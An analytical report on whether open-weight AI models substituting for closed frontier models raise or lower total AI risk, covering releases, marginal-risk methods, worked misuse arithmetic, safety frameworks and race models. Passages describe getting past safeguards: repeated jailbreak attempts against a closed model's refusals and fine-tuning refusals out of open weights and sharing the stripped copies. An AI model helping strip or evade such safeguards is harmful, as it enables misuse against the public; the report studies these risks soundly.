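# Open-weight models as substitutes for closed frontier AI, and their effect on total AI risk

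## Open-weight and closed models, and what it means to switch

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service that the developer or its partners run. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Moonshot AI's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM models, both from Chinese companies, are open-weight, as are some models from Meta, OpenAI and Amazon. At the end of 2026, the most capable publicly known models, called the frontier, are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind.

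A model is a substitute for another if it does the task well enough, at an acceptable cost, to replace it. For many tasks, an open-weight model some months behind the frontier is good enough. Supporters of open weights see this as a way to avoid depending on a handful of companies. Critics reply that nobody can take back a published model, whoever ends up using it. Both points are true, so the dispute is about how much each one matters.

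### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to compute a reply to a user's text, one fragment of a word (a token) at a time. Training sets the weights and is the expensive step. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a copy of the weights can use the model without paying those costs, and pays only to run it.

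That price can still be high. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. GLM-5.2 has only 753 billion parameters but is almost as large, at 1.51 terabytes, because it takes up about two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3's parameters are rounded to a four-bit format, or half a byte each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. This rounding, called quantisation, saves memory but sometimes reduces quality.

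To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory, plus roughly a fifth more for working data. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at one byte per parameter. These cost about $200,000, not including the servers around them. Newer designs use only a fraction of the weights for each token, which reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed. Muse Spark Open, Meta's model of October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) reports that the company ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

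A user without such machines can rent them from a cloud company, or can send requests to a hosting company that runs the model for many customers. Seven hosts were already offering Kimi K3 when Willison wrote about the release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. To the user, a hosted model looks much like a closed service. Hosting is also the easiest way to avoid high infrastructure or computing costs, the challenge with open models that developers cite most often. In the survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of 1,411 respondents cited it.

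### Open weights, open source and access through a service

Most downloadable AI models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and the right to use, change and share it. The nearest equivalent in AI would include the training data and training code, which most developers withhold. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences. None included the information about training data that the definition requires. The term is confusing partly because an AI system combines code, data and learned parameters, and a company can release or withhold each separately, as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains. Some models are fully open. *Open Language Models*, a 2026 Harvard lecture by Nathan Lambert,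 gives as examples OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI. Licences also vary, and some restrict large commercial users.

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can test and change the model, but they need its training data and code to rebuild it or retrace how it came to behave as it does. Not having the data and code is a real loss for science, but it makes little difference to substitution or misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model.

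Access to closed models also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues describe a range that begins with models nobody outside the company can use. Some models are available only through a single application. Customers can connect their own software to others through a programming interface, or API, and can fine-tune a few of these, which means training them further on new data to change their behaviour. In all these cases, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its partners control.

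### What changes once the weights are public

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer. According to Solaiman and colleagues, this lets the developer monitor requests, limit their number, check who is asking, and block an account at any time. The developer can also correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model altogether. These measures, together with the refusals trained into the model, make up its safeguards against misuse.

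The developer of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, invite outside testers, or release the model to small groups first. After publication, it can offer a better version but cannot make anyone install it, see what people do with private copies, or stop them from fine-tuning the refusals away. Companies that build products on the model inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and may never apply a fix.

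Release is also irreversible, as Meta learned with its first LLaMA model. On 24 February 2023 the company offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later a link to download the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. Users put copies on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the big sites significantly hinders casual malicious users, though a determined person can still find a copy.

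LLaMA's weights leaked, and the same could happen to a model that its developer means to keep closed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Much of the appeal of open-weight models to users is that the developer has no control over them. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, lists auditability, modification, privacy and ownership of decisions among the reasons for adoption. Someone who runs a model on private hardware sends no documents to another company. The model also stays the same, whereas a service can replace the model behind it without notice, which is a nuisance for anyone who has tested a product against one version. Users can fine-tune the model without asking, and no developer can cut them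 off. This last advantage drew attention in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5 after a US government restriction. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

How much of this a user actually gets depends on who runs the model.

| Who has the technical means to... | Closed model, developer's service | Open-weight model, hosting company's service | Open-weight model, user's own hardware |
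|---|---|---|---|
| read the requests | Developer or its partner | Hosting company | User only |
| block a user | Developer or its partner | Hosting company, though the user can try another | Nobody |
| change the version | Developer | Hosting company, though the user can keep a copy of the old weights | User only |
| fine-tune the model | Customers, where the developer allows it | Customers, where the host allows it, or anyone who downloads the weights | User, without limit |

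A company that moves from a closed service to a hosted open-weight model therefore exchanges one supplier for another. It is better off mainly because other suppliers offer the same model.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

After the LLaMA leak, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in June 2023. Their letter argued that developers can update and control centralised models in response to abuse, while a released model will always be available to people who mean harm (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Critics still make this argument. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and by Lambert's timeline the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek had also released open models by mid-2024.

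In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several standard benchmarks. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

The releases of 2026 are much larger. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June; Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, called it a "monster" for its size. Kimi K3 followed on 27 July. In August Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops. In an accompanying essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October.

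Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on the company's own unpublished software tasks but fell short of the current generation. Amazon has optimised Ergo for its own chips. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it is unclear how easily customers will at first be able to run the model on their own infrastructure.

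### One user, many users and one release

Arguments about open weights often conflate three acts that affect risk differently: one user switching to an open-weight model, many users switching, and a developer releasing such a model.

A law firm that moves its contract review from a closed service to Kimi K3 on rented machines no longer depends on the closed developer. It also takes on the work of securing and maintaining the system, and loses whatever monitoring the developer provided. The switch changes almost nothing for anyone else, because the weights were already public and the firm's choice gives criminals no new tool. The exception is when a user who intends harm switches to escape monitoring and bans.

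When many users switch to open-weight models, closed developers lose revenue, which weakens their control over the technology and may change how fast they build and how much they spend on safety. A smaller share of AI use passes through monitored services. If one open-weight model becomes popular, its flaws spread into thousands of products that no single company can fix.

An open-weight release permanently changes what everyone can do, even if hardly anyone switches to the model, and a few dangerous users are enough to make that matter. Releases are usually judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By this measure, a model no better than ten others already in circulation adds very little. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that small additions can compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of ten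 successive releases raises the yearly chance of some harm by 5% over the level before it. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the chance by 63%, since 1.05^10 is about 1.63.

Customer demand for open-weight models gives developers a reason to release them. Amazon, for example, cites its customers' wish for control as a reason for opening Ergo. But one ordinary customer adds very little to that demand, so it is a mistake to hold that customer responsible for the full risk of the release. It is also a mistake to infer that a release was safe for everybody else because it made a customer more independent.

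### Total risk

Total risk is the expected harm to society from all AI systems, including closed ones. It is the sum of every possible harm, each multiplied by its probability. The sum includes four kinds of harm.

Misuse is intentional harm, such as fraud, a cyberattack or an attempt to make a biological weapon. Accidents are unintended failures, such as a model giving wrong medical advice or an AI agent deleting the wrong files. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a model starts to behave dangerously, its developer can shut down its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. Concentration of power is the harm that follows when a few companies or governments hold a technology that everyone else depends on and can use it to dominate them.

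Bengio and colleagues sort the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. This report treats concentration of power as a separate risk because it is the harm that open weights could most directly reduce. Lambert lists concern about it among the main motives of people who want open models. Even Hawley and Blumenthal, in a letter otherwise critical of Meta, worried that centralised AI could further entrench incumbent technology companies.

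A release can push these harms in opposite directions, raising the risk of misuse while it loosens the grip of the leading companies. There is no common unit in which to add a somewhat likelier pandemic to a somewhat less lopsided market, so any verdict on the total rests partly on judgement. The evidence can still narrow the range of reasonable answers to three questions:

1. Does switching to open-weight models reduce dependence on closed AI companies, and which dependences remain?
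2. What risks does the release of open weights add to those that already exist?
3. Does society's total risk from advanced AI rise or fall when such substitutes are available?

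## Theory: how an available substitute changes the risk of misuse

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what is already possible, and it can be hard to measure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turns the idea into a checklist for judging evidence about open-weight models, which it calls "open foundation models". Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host such models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

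### Six steps for judging marginal risk

The checklist borrows from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. It covers one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state-backed group have different resources and would use a model differently.
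2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent scam emails tailored to their victims (spear phishing) long before language models existed, so the analyst needs to know how much harm they were already doing.
3. Describe the existing defences. Some are technical, such as spam filters. Others are legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks what open models add, given the existing risk and defences. A filter that catches scam emails written by people may also catch those written by a model.
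5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defences change in response to threats, and open models can contribute to them, for example by helping to detect disinformation.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

An analyst assessing marginal risk has to choose a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow either the world as it is or a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through a service. They warn against assuming that the service would be safe, since users can get around its safeguards too.

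They then applied the checklist to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one study was complete, and the table lists the steps missing altogether from the others.

| Kind of misuse | Steps missing from the study |
|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Existing defences, marginal risk, uncertainty |
| Cyberattacks | Existing risk, marginal risk, uncertainty |
| Disinformation | Existing defences, marginal risk |
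| Biological weapons | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence, uncertainty |
| Voice-cloning scams | None |
| Sexual images of real people made without consent | Existing defences, uncertainty |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

Two of the seven studies addressed every step, though one of them covered some steps only in part. Four had no evidence of marginal risk, which is the evidence most needed for a decision about release. Those four therefore cannot show whether open models increased the danger, though, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, this does not make them wrong.

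The missing steps also explain why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments. One group of researchers found that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, but the first group was describing a threat and the second the existing risk.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made these with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 using older techniques. Open image models could be fine-tuned on a particular person. People with no technical skill could then use the fine-tuned model, often on a laptop or phone. Several documented incidents had already harmed victims. Websites can take down the images and the fine-tuned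 models, but nobody can withdraw the general models that the fine-tuned ones are built on. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found. The researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in automating this search with open models. They also doubted that monitoring closed models would help much, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

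That verdict assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The second assumption now looks much less certain. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its closed model Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An open-weight model with that ability would need a new analysis.

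Rare catastrophes are harder to assess, because there may be no incidents to count. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not yet happened, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Three years without a catastrophic attack, for example, would be weak evidence that a release was harmless. If the release raised the expected number of such attacks from 0.02 to 0.1 a year, and attacks happened independently, the chance of seeing none in three years would fall only from 94% to 74%.

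### A worked example

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and does not get developers to coordinate their releases. It also covers only deliberate misuse. Even for misuse, total risk depends on things that are easy to miss when studying a single release, such as how many people want to do harm and what they do when a closed model refuses to help them.

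An invented example shows how these things combine. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt some serious attack each year. Without AI, 0.1% of them succeed, which makes 1.0 expected success. With a capable model helping them, 0.5% succeed. At first the only such model is closed, and its safeguards stop 90% of these people from getting help. That leaves 900 people with the unaided success rate and 100 with the aided one:

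900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.005 = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4

Then a developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. If all 1,000 people can use it, expected successes rise to 1,000 × 0.005 = 5.0.

| Situation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 |
| Closed model only, with safeguards that stop 90% | 1.4 |
| Closed model and an equal open-weight model | 5.0 |
| Closed model and two equal open-weight models | 5.0 |
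| Closed and open-weight models, after new defences halve aided success | 2.5 |

The marginal risk of the first open release is 4.0 successes compared with a world without AI, and 3.6 compared with a world that has only the closed model. The second open release has a marginal risk of zero. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether open releases are dangerous if they use different baselines.

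In the general formula, N is the number of would-be misusers, p₀ is their success rate without AI, p₁ is their success rate with it, and s is the share of these people that the closed model's safeguards stop.

- With only the closed model, expected successes are N × [s × p₀ + (1 − s) × p₁].
- With an equal open-weight model that everyone can use, they are N × p₁.
- The difference is N × s × (p₁ − p₀).

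The difference equals the harm that the closed model's safeguards were preventing. If the safeguards stopped only half of the would-be misusers, the expected number of successes would be 3.0 before the open release, and the release would add 2.0. If they stopped nobody, the release would add nothing. So anyone who thinks closed safeguards are easy to break should worry less about open releases increasing misuse.

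Real safeguards are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, in this case to get help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't show what share of people would be stopped, because one person can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Much therefore depends on whether the company notices and restricts such a user after the first few attempts, which it can do only with a model that it runs itself.

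The formula also implies that developers of open-weight models should become cautious at a lower level of capability than developers of closed models. In the example, the closed model adds 0.4 expected successes to the 1.0 that would happen anyway. An open-weight model, whose users can remove any safeguards, would add the same 0.4 if it raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.14%. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that the test thresholds for extra precautions should be more conservative before an open release, because the same dangerous capability is more likely to lead to misuse. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

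### What switching changes, and what happens to closed safeguards

When an ordinary user such as the law firm switches to an open-weight model, none of the numbers in the example change, so the switch adds no misuse directly. The switches that matter for misuse are by the 900 people the closed model turned away.

Closed safeguards also lose their effect once those 900 people can use the open-weight model. Before the open release, a developer that improved its safeguards to stop 99% of misusers instead of 90% would reduce expected successes from 1.4 to 1.04. After the release, the same improvement achieves nothing, because the additional people it stops can use the open-weight model too. The safeguards can still hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expects Astra's extra checks to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems.

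This conclusion assumes that the substitute is as capable as the closed model, which is often not the case. Suppose the open-weight model is some months behind and raises the success rate only to 0.2%. Expected successes are then 900 × 0.002 + 100 × 0.005 = 2.3, still well below 5.0. The closed model's safeguards keep most of their value because they restrict access to abilities that open-weight models do not have yet.

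An open-weight model can also match the closed model's ability but be harder to use. According to Tse and colleagues, running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. If half of the 900 people the closed model refuses cannot get the open-weight model to work, the expected number of successes is 3.2. A second release that is no more capable but small enough for a laptop could then give the other half a model they can use, raising the figure to 5.0. An equally capable second release therefore adds risk if it is cheaper or easier to use than the first.

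Lack of skill is probably a weaker barrier than lack of hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that once one person has stripped the safeguards from a model, they can share the altered version with many others, who do not need to know how it was done.

### The shifting baseline

Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can compound, and this also applies to the worked example. Suppose ten developers release open-weight models one after another, and each model raises the aided success rate by 10% over a baseline that includes the earlier releases. The rate grows by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, from 0.5% to 1.3%, and expected successes rise from 5.0 to 13.

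A rule that allowed any release adding less than 20% to the current risk would let all ten models through. If the rule instead measured the increase from the level before the first release, it would stop the second model, which would bring the total increase to 21%.

Some safety policies measure a model's risk against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for models that could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and compares that help with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses the same baseline year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and compares that help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a model cannot fall below the threshold just because other models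 have become equally dangerous.

The objection to a fixed baseline is that it would block releases even when they don't increase misuse. In the worked example, the second open-weight model makes misusers five times as likely to succeed as they would be without AI, so it would fail any test that compares it with a world without AI. But blocking it would prevent no attacks and would deprive people of its benefits. The problem would grow as an ability spreads, because more models would fail the test, including small ones far from the frontier.

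The objection is convincing for true duplicates but less so for a series of slightly better models, because each of the ten developers could say, almost truthfully, that its model was a duplicate. The present is the better baseline for judging what one release adds, and a fixed year is better for judging how far total risk has moved and whether society needs stronger defences or a limit that applies to all developers.

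Developers sometimes argue instead that someone else would soon release an equal model anyway. Even if this is true, releasing early does some harm. If the rival model would have come out six months later, an early release in the worked example adds half a year of extra attacks, or 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8 expected successes. The prediction may also be self-fulfilling. If every developer releases because it expects the others to, they jointly cause a release that none of them could have prevented alone.

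### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals

Two leading closed developers allow for their rivals' behaviour in their own safety policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are. The clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported.

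In the worked example, these conditions would demand little after an open release. If an equal open-weight model is available to everyone, OpenAI could remove all its safeguards and expected successes would stay at 5.0, so overall risk would not increase. Almost any safeguard would also be more protective than the open-weight model's, which users can remove. The conditions would demand more if some people cannot run the open-weight model. In the version of the example where half of those refused cannot run it, removing the closed safeguards would raise expected successes from 3.2 to 5.0. Assessing the risk therefore requires knowing who can use the substitute as well as what it can do.

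Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version committed the company to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the July 2026 version, it says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

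The new policy defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the company's own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

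Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. This partly addresses the shifting-baseline problem, since readers can at least see the total risk. Some of its other commitments are stricter when it has no close rival. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

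GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is concerned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it will not follow in practice.

Neither policy singles out open-weight models, but an open release is the clearest case for both. Anyone can download the model and check what it does, which makes it easier to confirm that the release has changed the risk. A rival with a closed model can add safeguards later, but nobody can add them to copies of an open model that people already have, so a developer that relaxes its own safeguards because of an open release may never have a reason to restore them.

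### The lag as time to prepare

So far the example has assumed that only AI models change misusers' success rate. Defenders can change it too, and they have the most to gain by acting before an open-weight model catches up. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time until then an "adaptation buffer". Society can see from frontier models what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the time to protect itself.

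Toner argues that training the most capable model gets more expensive each year, while matching last year's best model gets cheaper. Policies aimed at the frontier can focus on a few huge computing clusters, but a policy to stop terrorists from getting help with a known virus has to control a fixed level of capability, which soon needs much less computing power. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

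A lasting ban on the spread of dangerous models would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Even with uranium, which is scarce and hard to enrich, non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

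Toner criticises open-source advocates who argue only that control would fail, and does not conclude that openness is harmless. In Toner's view, society needs some other protection if AI that can cause catastrophes is coming. Writing as a non-specialist, Toner sketches options that include helping operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, building the newest AI into widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a related case for adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do.

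In the worked example, defences that halve aided success reduce expected successes after an open release from 5.0 to 2.5. Without the release, the same defences reduce them from 1.4 to 1.15. The release therefore adds 1.35 successes with the defences and 3.6 without them. Even with the defences, the 2.5 successes expected after the release are more than the 1.4 expected with neither the release nor the defences. To get back to 1.4, the defences would have to cut aided success by 72%.

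Defenses also have to be ready in time. Suppose that they take 18 months to build, that open-weight models lag by six months, and that forecasters see the new capability coming three months before any model has it. Even if work starts with the forecast, society is unprotected for the first nine months after open-weight models gain the capability. If misuse succeeds 5.0 times a year without the defenses and 2.5 times with them, that gap leads to about 1.9 extra successes. Three more months of lag or three more months of warning would each prevent about 0.6 of these. Toner recommends lengthening the buffer in both ways, through modest delays before capabilities become widely available and better forecasts of which dangerous ones are coming.

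OpenAI's plan for Astra shows how a company can use the lag. The plan gives the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have an equally capable model without such restrictions.

The buffer can fail in several ways, some of which Toner names. Progress may be so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. There is no lag at all if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if an open-weight developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability. Some defences may be too hard to complete in time, such as overhauling security at thousands of companies that run critical infrastructure.

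For other kinds of misuse, no known defence works well enough. Kapoor and colleagues found few good options against sexual images made without consent, so a longer lag would mostly have postponed the harm. Defensive research can also help attackers, since they can use a tool built to find and fix flaws to look for ones to exploit. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it.

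The buffer is also useless if nobody acts during it, and the record so far is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, and that a fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI held $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger, but it also covers other causes. By comparison, the companies behind a single data-centre project, Stargate, had pledged $500 billion over four years. Bengio and colleagues add that many measures to make society more resilient are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. There is therefore little evidence yet on how well defences work, and the halving of aided success in the worked example is an assumption.

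Toner limits the argument to misuse. Toner is much less confident that preparation during the lag would protect anyone from a loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of bad actors but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

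## Theory: effects on competition between developers and on concentration of power

The worked example assumes that closed developers keep building at the same pace regardless of which open-weight models exist. But a good substitute limits what they can charge, which may change how much they spend on training and how long they test a model before releasing it. It also changes who holds powerful AI. These indirect effects could outweigh the direct effect on misuse, but they are much harder to measure because nobody can observe the same industry without open weights.

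### Openness and a closer race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before large downloadable models existed. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

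If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them is closer. Bostrom's main worry is that a leader with close rivals cannot pause without risking its lead. If, for example, a control mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works, a team that does this work may fall behind a less careful one. For the same reason, the leader may reject a safety measure that makes its AI slower.

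Bostrom also sees advantages in openness. It lets outsiders study the systems, which he suggests helps safety research more than other research, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works. Openness also makes the race closer, so one small group is less likely to capture the benefits. He still concludes, tentatively, that the closer race looks bad on balance for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

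Weights differ from the algorithms that Bostrom had in mind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone become a frontier developer. Today, most people who download a model can use it but lack the enormous computing power needed to build a better one, so an open release adds many users but few competitors.

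The race among closed developers is also already close. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, July 2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, reported that the top model on the ranking site LMArena had changed 21 times in 39 months. The four leading companies, all mainly closed developers, were almost level. A company that paused for six months would fall behind those rivals even if nobody published any weights.

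### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the worry about close races into a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

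A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n, because all n teams are equally likely to win. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

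s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
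| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions, which makes every case safer. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In this model, the risk of disaster generally rises as teams learn more about capabilities. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but when enmity and μ are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own. When all teams' capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.25 ahead accepts a 75% chance.

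An open-weight developer that narrows the gap could put a leader in this position. In the model, however, information means knowledge of how capable each team is, not access to the technology itself. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. The first formula depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams (e × n), so halving enmity exactly offsets doubling the number of teams. Publishing weights might increase the number of teams by bringing in new competitors, and reduce enmity by making it less bad to lose. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

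Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share the benefits of advanced AI have less reason to rush, but only if nobody can back out of the commitment. A policy of open release is easy to reverse. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Meta released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, as a closed model in October 2026, then published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later.

The model is also a limited guide to open weights because it describes a single race with a permanent winner, while real developers release a series of AI models and need revenue from customers to fund the next one.

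### Price caps and the money for frontier training

One argument that open-weight substitutes slow AI development is that they discourage investment. In July 2026 Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and had helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan, wrote that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (capital spending). On this view, investors will not fund the next training run if a free model soon matches each expensive one. Chizhik (2026), who reports the exchange in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, notes that Ball works for a company that competes with open models.

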